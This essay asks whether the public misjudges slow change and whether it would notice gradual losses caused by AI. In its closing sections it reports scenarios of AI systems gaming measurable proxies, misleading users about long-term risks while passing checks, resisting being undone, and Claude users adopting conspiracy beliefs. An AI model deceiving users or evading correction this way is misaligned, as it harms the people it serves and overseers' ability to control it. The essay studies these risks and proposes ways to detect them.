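| Dots, faces and proposals | Set by the researchers | One session | Direct | Is this one blue, threatening or ethical? | The standard moves | Exact |
| AI tools and skills | Claude got worse and recovered; AI slowed programmers | Weeks to months | Direct | Spontaneous complaints, or time saved | Some complaints were right; programmers thought they were faster | A company's own account, and a randomised trial |

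The weather and laboratory studies show that a baseline or standard moved, but they did not measure whether people thought things had got better or worse. Without those studies, so few cases are left that almost any rule would fit some of them by chance. The table is therefore more useful for ruling out explanations than for establishing one.

### Direct experience and hearsay

Perhaps people are accurate about what they see for themselves and too gloomy about what they hear from others. Americans are much less likely to say crime has risen near home than in the country as a whole. Mastroianni and Gilbert found that people who thought morality had declined in general believed the people they had known for years had become more moral.

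But people often make mistakes even about things they have experienced directly. The programmers in METR's trial misjudged how AI affected their own speed, and Queensland's fishers overstated their own typical catches.

People may misremember even their own health. In *Relationships Between Self-Rated Health at Three Time Points*, people in every age group rated their health five years earlier as better than people five years younger rated their current health. This suggests that people overrate their past health, although the younger group may have been less healthy than the older group was at that age.

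News can also draw attention to rare dangers. As murders rose sharply in 2020, more Americans said crime was rising nationally but fewer said it was rising locally, and both answers may have been reasonable. Direct experience seems to make people less likely to report decline, but it does not reliably make them more accurate.

### Lifetimes and generations

Another possible rule is that people miss changes that began before their time and exaggerate those they lived through. Few young Mexican fishers knew that large fish had once been common. Americans rated people as about equally kind in the decades before their own birth, and believed kindness had declined only since then.

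But people also miss changes that happen during their own lives. The people in the Black Forest who wrongly reported no change were describing only the years since they turned 18. Americans stopped remarking on unusual temperatures within a few years.

People can also believe in a decline they could not have witnessed in full. Before talking to a language model trained on old texts, participants in one study believed that morality had declined over a century.

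### Countable goods and moving standards

Which error people make might depend partly on whether they can count or measure what they are judging. People can weigh a fish, but they can change what they mean by "kind" or "threatening", as the laboratory participants did.

People see false declines even in things that can be measured, such as safety from burglary and cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Temperature can also be measured, but people seem to have made the opposite error with it by treating unusual weather as normal.

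The laboratory studies showed that a moving standard can also produce either error. Whether a good can be counted mainly affects how easily researchers can prove a mistake.

### Questions about change and about the present

The wording of the question has the clearest effect. Mastroianni and Gilbert found a widespread belief in moral decline when pollsters asked about change, but steady ratings when they asked about the present. Republicans and Democrats also differed much less in whether they would be afraid to walk near home at night than in whether they thought national crime had risen.

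Part of this difference is a matter of definition. Someone who says only that people are fairly honest today has made no claim about the past, so the answer cannot be a false report of decline.

People also don't always answer "worse" when asked about change. Most people in Harbin correctly described how their river had changed, and seahorse fishers in the Philippines reported no trend where their landings showed none. People can also get the present wrong. Americans rated several cities as unsafe that were heading for their lowest murder rates in decades, and hunters overestimated how many badgers and martens lived around them.

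### The combinations researchers have not tested

These rules are hard to separate because researchers have mostly studied either real declines that people saw for themselves or supposed declines that they learned about mainly from others.

| What happened | People know mainly from experience | People know mainly from news or hearsay |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual, lasting decline | Mexican and Brazilian fisheries; declining British birds | Climate change, but without a measure of how large people thought the change was |
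| Sudden or short decline | The faults in Claude | The rise in murder in 2020 |
| No decline, or an improvement | Seahorse catches from 1996 to 2007; Harbin's recovering river | Kindness and honesty; national crime in most years |

The top right cell is nearly empty. If people correctly reported a long decline they knew only from the news, they might be well informed, or they might report decline whatever happens. Researchers would need similar cases without a decline to tell the difference.

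There is also no case of a long, real decline in something people judge by a standard that shifts, such as politeness. The closest case is the group of about 11 people who watched blue dots become more common in a single session.

### Working out the past from the present

The psychologist Michael Ross proposed in 1989 that people partly infer what they used to be like instead of remembering it. They start with a characteristic as it is now, then apply an implicit theory (a belief they may never have put into words) about whether it tends to stay the same or change.

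Suppose a man of 60 rates his memory at 5 out of 10 and would have rated it at 6 when he was 30. If he believes that memory is stable, he will conclude that it was also 5 at 30 and miss the real loss of one point. If he believes that memory fades by a point every decade, he will conclude that it was 8 and report a loss of three points, three times the real one.

This could explain why none of the four rules holds in every case. The same person may believe that forests stay the same and that manners get worse, regardless of what they have seen of either.

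People do hold mistaken theories of stability. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 Americans how much 25 characteristics change on average between the ages of 15 and 90. Participants thought the five main personality traits, such as extraversion, changed less than nearly everything else on the list. But long-running surveys of 166,971 people in four countries showed that average levels of these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health and income, and often more. Participants were not recalling their own past, so the study doesn't show whether this mistaken theory affects memory.

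The evidence for theories of decline is less direct. The health study suggests that people may have inferred their earlier health from the general knowledge that health worsens with age. But it also offers two other explanations, and its ratings can't show which of the three is right. People may have forgotten more of the bad times than the good, or they may have come to tolerate more health problems as they aged, which would make their past health seem good by comparison.

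Mastroianni and Gilbert found that Americans were more likely to report moral decline when a poll question covered a longer period, as would be expected if people believe that morality declines steadily. But people who believe this should also rate the decades before their birth higher than the year they were born, and participants did not. Biased memory explains that result more easily, unless people believe that the decline began during their own lifetimes.

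Ross accepted that people apply these theories only under certain conditions but did not explore what those conditions were, according to *Implicit Theories and Context in Personal Recollection* (2000), a study of how Romanians remembered their political and economic past. This gap is serious because an account that allows either theory can explain either error after the fact. To test such an account, researchers have to measure what people believe about change separately from what they remember. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* did this by asking people whether things tend to change more over long periods before asking how they themselves had changed.

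### Misjudged changes in public attitudes

In *Widespread misperceptions of long-term attitude change*, Mastroianni and Dana (2022) tested beliefs about society in a similar way. They chose 51 questions, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and gender, that pollsters had asked at least twice, at least ten years apart. Each of 943 Americans then estimated how people had answered 20 of these questions in the earliest and latest polls.

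The poll records suit this test unusually well because participants were guessing what people had told pollsters, and the pollsters still have those answers. The guesses can be checked against them even if the answers were insincere or a word had changed its meaning.

On average, participants overestimated the change on 29 questions, underestimated it on 10, and were right on two. On another 10 they got the direction wrong, which includes seeing a change where there was none and missing one that had happened. For example, they exaggerated the growth in willingness to vote for a woman as president. They also thought support for banning handguns had risen since 1987, when it had fallen. But they underestimated how far opposition to interracial marriage in the family had dropped since 1990.

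In *You're probably wrong about how things have changed*, his own account of the research, Mastroianni reports that neither having lived through a period nor having a personal stake in the subject helped people judge change more accurately. Older and younger people were equally biased, however far back the question went. Women were no better than men at judging changes in attitudes to gender, and members of racial minorities were no better than others at judging changes in attitudes to race.

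People's shared beliefs about how society has changed explain more of the errors. In a second study, Mastroianni and Dana also asked participants what each answer suggested about a person's politics. Participants overestimated the shift towards liberal answers, and overestimated it more on questions they associated more strongly with being liberal or conservative. They seem to have assumed that the past was very conservative and estimated the old poll results from that.

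The theory doesn't explain the answers to every question. Participants thought attitudes to immigration had become more conservative, when those attitudes had become more favourable. Mastroianni suggests that people drew this conclusion from Donald Trump's election in 2016, letting a prominent event override their usual theory.

These results concern change in general, not decline specifically. Some people see a liberal shift as an improvement and others see it as a decline, so someone who exaggerates the shift could be an optimist or a declinist. The study is therefore a good test of Ross's account but only an indirect test of declinism.

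### Were people really so wrong?

Mastroianni and Dana counted an average estimate as wrong if it differed from the real change by more than chance would explain. Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling, in *The accuracy of gist* (2025), think this standard was too strict. In Mastroianni and Dana's first study, about 370 people judged each question. If their estimates of change typically varied by 25 percentage points, an average estimate only 3 points off would have counted as wrong.

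Vartanova and colleagues reanalysed data from Mastroianni and Dana's study and two other American studies. In all three, the correlation across questions between perceived and actual change was just over 0.7. Among people who thought an attitude had changed, 70 per cent on average got the direction right. Nearly everyone tended to see more change on questions where attitudes had changed more.

The 70 per cent figure leaves out anyone who answered "no change", the error that shifting baselines predict. People with a general belief that society has become more liberal would also often get the direction right, because many of these attitudes did move that way. Vartanova and colleagues reply that people could not work out from such a belief which attitudes had changed most. But they might be able to if they expect the most political subjects to have changed most and are often right.

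The two analyses are compatible because an error that is the same for every question doesn't affect a correlation. If people added 17 points to every change, all their estimates would be wrong, but the correlation would stay the same. People can therefore be poor at judging how much something has changed and still be fairly good at judging which of two things has changed more.

Vartanova and colleagues also found that people tended to underestimate the fastest changes, such as the growth in support for gay marriage, but overestimation was the most common error in the original study. People may assume that almost all attitudes changed a moderate amount, which would lead them to overestimate small changes and underestimate large ones.

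### Combining the two biases

A simple model can show how one person could make both errors:

perceived change = (present level − recent baseline) − *c*

The recent baseline is the average of the last few years. The constant *c* is how much better memory and news together make the past seem than it was. In the imaginary town where behaviour never changed, a resident believed that kindness had fallen by 17 percentage points, so *c* is 17 here. With a five-year baseline, a good that changes by one point a year always differs from its baseline by three points. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

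| Real change each year | Real change after 50 years | Present level minus baseline | Perceived change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point better | 50 points better | +3 | −14 |
| None | None | 0 | −17 |
| 1 point worse | 50 points worse | −3 | −20 |

The person says "worse" in all three cases. She imagines a loss of 17 points when nothing has changed, and she overlooks 30 points of a 50-point loss. The good would have to improve by almost six points a year before she noticed any improvement.

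The same person can make either error about a real decline, depending on how long it has lasted. Suppose something gets one point worse each year, and from the fifth year on she always judges it to be 20 points worse than it was at the start. After 10 years she overestimates the loss, which is only 10 points. After 20 years she is right, and from then on she underestimates it by more each year. A survey taken early in the decline would find declinism, and one taken much later would find a shifting baseline, although her way of judging had not changed.

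We can learn very little from her answer "worse", but more from comparing her answers. If she sees one river as 20 points worse and another as 17 points worse, the constant cancels out, leaving a difference of three points. With a five-year baseline, this means the first river is losing a point a year more than the second, though we still can't tell how much either has lost in total.

Some evidence suggests that people keep track of differences even when they misremember levels. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy* compared what people working from home said about their productivity and stress at the time with what they recalled later. The levels they recalled were biased, but the same bias affected both March and June, so the recalled change between the two months was more accurate. A few months is much shorter than the period most of the cases cover, but the correlations that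 Vartanova and colleagues found over several decades point the same way.

However, the constant cancels out only if it is the same on both sides of the comparison. Republicans and Democrats shifted their answers about crime in opposite directions after the presidency changed hands, so comparing polls from before and after an election could measure politics more than crime. Asking the same people about two similar goods in one interview would be safer, though they may hold different theories about each.

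The constant may also grow with time, as the Queensland fishers' overestimates did. Nobody has measured both parts of the model in the same people, so it is only a possible explanation of how the biases fit together.

### How much the answer "worse" is worth

A report of decline is stronger evidence the more often people make it when the decline is real (the hit rate) relative to when there is none (the false alarm rate). After such a report, the odds that a good has declined are the prior odds multiplied by the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate.

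Suppose that in one group, 75 per cent of people report decline when it is real and 70 per cent report it when it is not. If decline and no decline seemed equally likely beforehand, one person's report of decline raises its probability from 50 to about 52 per cent. In a second group, where 60 per cent report decline when it is real and 20 per cent when it is not, the same report raises the probability to 75 per cent. The second group misses more real declines, but its reports are far more useful.

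| Illustrative hit rate | Illustrative false alarm rate | Probability of decline after "worse" | Probability of decline after "not worse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 70% | 52% | 45% |
| 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |

Even the second group's reports can mislead when decline is rare. If only one good in ten is declining, a report of "worse" from that group raises the probability that a good is declining from 10 to 25 per cent, so three in four such reports would be false.

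Surveying more people reduces random error but not the errors that respondents share. A random sample of 1,000 could distinguish a population in which 75 per cent say "worse" from one in which 70 per cent do, because chance would typically move the result by only about 1.4 points. But to read the higher figure as a sign of decline, a researcher would need to know that 70 per cent was the normal level when nothing was wrong, and that this level had stayed the same. If respondents all follow the same news, a run of frightening stories could raise the figure by five points even if the thing they were asked about had not changed.

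The crime polls come close to the less informative of these examples. Their hit rate was 100 per cent and their false alarm rate 92 per cent, so a majority answer of "more" would raise the probability of a real rise in violent crime from 50 to only 52 per cent. The hit rate is based on only three years, though. Rises were also much rarer than falls in this period, so violent crime had risen in only three of the 15 years in which most Americans said crime was up.

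## Whether people could notice slow losses caused by AI

Researchers could check beliefs about crime against two long records. Nobody keeps comparable records for much of what people fear losing to AI, so judgments about whether the public would notice those losses depend heavily on how much one trusts public perception in general.

### What the predictions claim

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes an AI catastrophe that begins gradually. Christiano argued that AI will be better at pursuing easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crimes, than the goals people care about, such as reducing crime. Police could reduce complaints by hiding their failures and giving people a false sense of security. He thought people would correct such problems until the systems became too complex for human reasoning to fix.

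Christiano thought many people would have a "vague sense that something has gone wrong", but there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that it had. He expected popular reform movements to aim mostly at the wrong things. Intellectuals would be unsure whether the situation was good or bad, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, they argue, institutions will have less reason to serve people, who could eventually lose any real influence. They say humans would "not necessarily" notice this and coordinate to stop it.

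Their main reason is that coordinating is difficult, since companies and states that held back would lose out to those that did not. But they also say people might not notice their loss of influence, because economic growth could mask it. People may also not realise how much institutions behave well because they need people, having never seen a society where institutions did not need them.

People may notice a loss too late to reverse it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI employees. He said people would eventually be unable to undo the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want it undone.

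### Would a gradual loss be easier to notice?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, replies that slowness is an advantage. It argues that people will understand the problem much better as it unfolds and could use powerful AI to help them respond, a chance that a sudden takeover would not give them.

The same notes describe how this could fail. People might come to prefer AI systems that play down the loss, and dismiss rigorous studies showing that these systems mislead them. The systems could be accurate on anything users can check but wrong about the long-term risks, so testing them on familiar facts would give users false confidence. People would then miss the loss because of the sources they had chosen, even if they remembered the past perfectly.

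Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls it implausible that societies would not reflect on what was happening to them. He objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would limit it, such as organised opposition. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect some people to resist but think competition will defeat them.

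Jedlička also points out that people act on their interpretation of events even when it is wrong. If customers wrongly believe a bank is about to fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. Strong opposition to AI would therefore not prove that people had perceived a loss correctly. Christiano and Jedlička both expect public unease, but they disagree mainly on whether it would be accurate and strong enough to change the outcome.

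### Two dismissals that can explain anything

Suppose a survey in 2035 finds that most people believe AI has made the public worse at reasoning. A critic can reply that people usually think things are getting worse, as they do about morality and crime. If the survey instead finds that most people have noticed no change, someone who predicted this decline can reply that shifting baselines would keep people from noticing it, as they may have done among young fishers in Mexico.

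Either reply could be correct. But someone who is sure there has been no loss can accept calm at face value and blame alarm on declinism, while someone who is sure of a loss can accept alarm and blame calm on shifting baselines, so neither ever has to change their mind. The mistake is choosing the explanation after seeing people's answers, which may still be informative.

Each reason for dismissing one answer makes the opposite answer more informative. Suppose the critic is right, and a majority of people report a loss in 95 per cent of cases when it is real and 80 per cent when it is not. If the probability of a loss was 50 per cent beforehand, it rises only to 54 per cent when a majority report one. But it falls to 20 per cent when a majority do not, because that result is four times as common without a loss as with one.

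Suppose instead that the defender is right, and a majority reports a loss in only 20 per cent of cases when it is real and 5 per cent when it is not. The probability that the loss is real then rises from 50 to 80 per cent if a majority reports it, and falls only to 46 per cent otherwise. Someone can consistently ignore both results only if they think people are equally likely to report a loss whether or not it has happened.

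To avoid the fault, both sides would have to say beforehand what they expect people to report if there is a loss and if there isn't. This is difficult with such general predictions, and a commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* asked for more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Christiano's prediction of a vague unease is particularly hard to use as a test, because polls find widespread unease about morality even though the available records show no clear decline.

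People can also be calm for reasons unrelated to either bias. One reader of *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* objected to the idea that people flinch from the subject. This reader dismissed the theory quickly because they thought their time was limited and expected most grand theories about AI to be worthless.

### Four losses with different witnesses and records

People fear several kinds of slow loss from AI, and they know about these losses in different ways. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the seven cases, and nobody has tested it for AI.

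| What people could lose | Who knows the earlier state directly | How long their memory is available | Possible independent record | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual skill | People who learned the work without AI | Until they retire | Tests and results of work without AI | Newcomers miss the loss; veterans may exaggerate it |
| Quality of shared information | Everyone, but only for what they read or watched | A lifetime, though later news can colour it | Dated archives that someone checks for accuracy | False alarms about the public; misses about one's own beliefs |
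| Control over decisions | People who used to make them | Until they change jobs or retire | Logs, and tests of whether people can overrule the system | Misses, until someone tries to use the control |
| Responsiveness of institutions | Few people; most rely on news | A lifetime, but politics can colour it | Comparisons of policy with public opinion | Either error, depending partly on who governs |

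People are better placed to notice a loss of individual skill than other slow losses. If a profession loses much of its skill within ten years, most of its members will have trained before the change, so generational amnesia would not have had time to spread. A faster loss is also easier to notice because it is larger compared with recent experience. A loss that takes 40 years is more likely to be missed, because by then almost nobody who learned the old way would still be working.

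With shared information, people who have been misled can't easily tell. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which Claude users came to believe conspiracy theories and similar distortions. Many appeared to act on these beliefs, and most expressed continued belief rather than regret. In another group of about 50, users who sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached often regretted it immediately. Someone who messages a former partner soon gets a reply, but someone with a false belief may never be corrected so clearly. The researchers could see regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation, so some users may have realised their mistake later.

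Loss of control over decisions is harder to observe because people may not notice it until they try to use that control. Christiano imagined military leaders issuing an order and finding that the automated institutions beneath them did not carry it out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also warns that people might not detect small reductions in control until they had already ceded authority. It suggests that tracking the same systems over time might reveal the trend, once researchers have defined more clearly what to look for.

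*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change goals, rules and who is in charge. It describes the danger of losing those means permanently. Counting the decisions AI makes would not be enough to detect that loss. A practical test would be to change a rule and see whether the system follows it.

Records of human approval can be misleading too. Suppose bank staff overrule 10 of every 100 loan recommendations from an AI system in its first year, but only 1 of every 100 in its fifth year. The system may have improved, or the staff may have stopped checking. The bank could find out by inserting some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the staff catch.

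Evidence of slow losses is weakest for institutions. Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers lack external reference points for measuring how well many social systems serve people. Some long records exist, such as labour's share of the American economy, which they put at around 60 per cent for over a century. A steep fall would show that the economy depended less on workers, but it would not show that governments had stopped listening to them.

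Opinion polls don't fill this gap well. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 per cent in 2024 to 67 per cent in 2026. The share fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. The two parties' answers about crime also moved in opposite directions after the presidency changed hands.

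### What Americans report and what they expect

Surveys that seem to show people have noticed AI weakening human abilities mostly record what people expect to happen. In June 2025, 53 per cent of Americans surveyed by Pew Research Center said AI would worsen people's ability to think creatively. Futurism reports the survey's figures for problem-solving and relationships. In February 2026, Pew surveyed 5,119 adults about the next 20 years and also asked chatbot users how using them affected their own lives.

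| Survey | Subject | Type of answer | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | People's creative thinking | Forecast | 53% | 16% |
| June 2025 | People's problem-solving | Forecast | 38% | 29% |
| June 2025 | People's relationships | Forecast | 50% | 5% |
| February 2026 | Society over 20 years | Forecast | 40% | 16% |
| February 2026 | Oneself over 20 years | Forecast | 31% | 23% |
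| February 2026 | One's own creativity | Report on chatbot use | 11% | 21% |
| February 2026 | How informed one is | Report on chatbot use | 5% | 28% |
| February 2026 | One's own relationships | Report on chatbot use | 7% | 6% |

The last three rows look low because they are shares of all adults, about half of whom don't use chatbots. Among users, roughly 43 per cent said chatbots helped their creativity and 22 per cent said they hurt it. These answers are still far more favourable than the forecast about creativity in general.

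The two surveys differ in whether they asked about the future or the present, about other people or the respondents themselves, and about AI in general or chatbots, so they do not show that people feared a loss and then found none. Only the forecasts include non-users. People who expect chatbots to harm them may avoid using them, which would make the reports more favourable.

The two 20-year forecasts are easier to compare because the same people answered both. Negative forecasts exceeded positive ones by 24 percentage points for society but only eight for oneself. Similarly, people are more pessimistic about crime nationally than about crime near home. But people could be right to worry more about society than about themselves, for example if they expect AI to harm younger generations more.

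Among adults under 30, 48 per cent expected a negative effect on society, compared with 37 per cent of those aged 50 or over, so older people's nostalgia doesn't explain the pessimism. Younger adults were also less positive about their own experience. A Pew Research Center chart from the same survey shows that people under 30, unlike older adults, said chatbots harmed their creativity about as often as they said chatbots helped it. Younger adults may have seen more of the effects because they use chatbots more, or they may have heard more warnings.

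None of these questions covers whether people's abilities without AI have changed. Someone who writes better stories with a chatbot but has become worse at writing them alone could truthfully say that it helps their creativity. People can also misjudge a tool's effect while using it, as did the programmers who wrongly thought AI had made them faster. It is too early to call the forecasts declinism, because they are about how creative people will be in 20 years.

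### How to detect a loss that people might miss

One remedy is to fix the standard before AI use spreads further, so that people don't gradually accept worse work or become harder to please. Examiners could set a test, agree how to mark it and keep sample answers for each grade. But a fixed standard can become a target, as in Christiano's example of police who meet a target for fewer complaints without making anyone safer. Examiners would therefore need to change the questions and keep them secret.

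*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a mathematical version of a fixed standard. It compares what a person can expect to achieve after relying on an AI adviser with what she could have achieved without it at the outset, and values both by her original goals. If she could have achieved 70 points at the outset and can now expect 60, she has lost 10 points, even if she would rate her situation at 80 by her present goals. The paper leaves changes in the goals themselves for later work, and its measure can't show whether the adviser manipulated her into new goals or she had good reasons to adopt them.

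Measures for a whole society have a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular content that humans create and the complexity of new laws. These would show how far AI had spread, but people would still have to decide how much was too much, and the paper lists those thresholds as an open research question. If nobody sets them before the figures arrive, each side can again explain the results as it likes.

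Periodically working without AI would give people evidence of their unaided skill that they otherwise wouldn't get. This would help most with personal amnesia and with mistaking the tool's ability for one's own. Combining many people's results can also reveal a change too small for any one of them to notice. Suppose skill falls by one point a year and individual scores typically vary by 15 points. If 1,000 people were tested each year, chance would typically move their average by about half a point, so a three-point fall after three years would be clear.

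These tests would miss skills that newcomers never acquired, unless examiners compared those newcomers with earlier ones. Regular practice without AI might also preserve the skill in the people tested while everyone else lost it. And the method is of little use for institutions, since a government can't easily stop using AI for a month to see how well it governs.

Comparison groups that don't use AI could show whether AI caused a decline. If reading scores fell equally among users and non-users, the cause would more likely be something else. But people with no exposure to AI are hard to find. About half of American adults told Pew Research Center that they don't use chatbots, but 60 per cent said they read AI summaries in search results. People who avoid both may differ from users in age, work or education, so researchers would have to assign access to AI at random where they can, or compare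 similar workplaces that adopt it at different times.

When a loss affects a whole society, people might have only other countries to compare their own with. Christiano expects countries that restrict AI to fall behind economically and militarily. If they do, being poorer might make their institutions work worse, which would hide any advantage from relying less on AI.

Diaries and archives correct memories that have faded or become too favorable. A doctor could record each month how confident she felt and what she found difficult, then reread the entries years later. But her words might change meaning, so a case she calls "hard" in 2035 might have been one she considered routine in 2025. Archived work avoids this problem if judges mark old and new examples together without knowing their dates. But an archive can't show what nobody thought to save, such as how a committee argued before it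 began asking an AI system for its opinion. Institutions with failures to hide should not have sole control of the archive.

People with long experience can correct generational amnesia by telling newcomers what was once normal, and they may remember things that no test measured, but they can also exaggerate. Fishers in Queensland recalled particular good and poor days more reliably than typical ones, so interviewers should ask veterans about specific cases. They should also ask about the past and the present separately. People who have left a profession may describe its past well but know little about its present. Researchers could record these accounts now and interview the same people again every few years to see how much their descriptions of the same past have changed.
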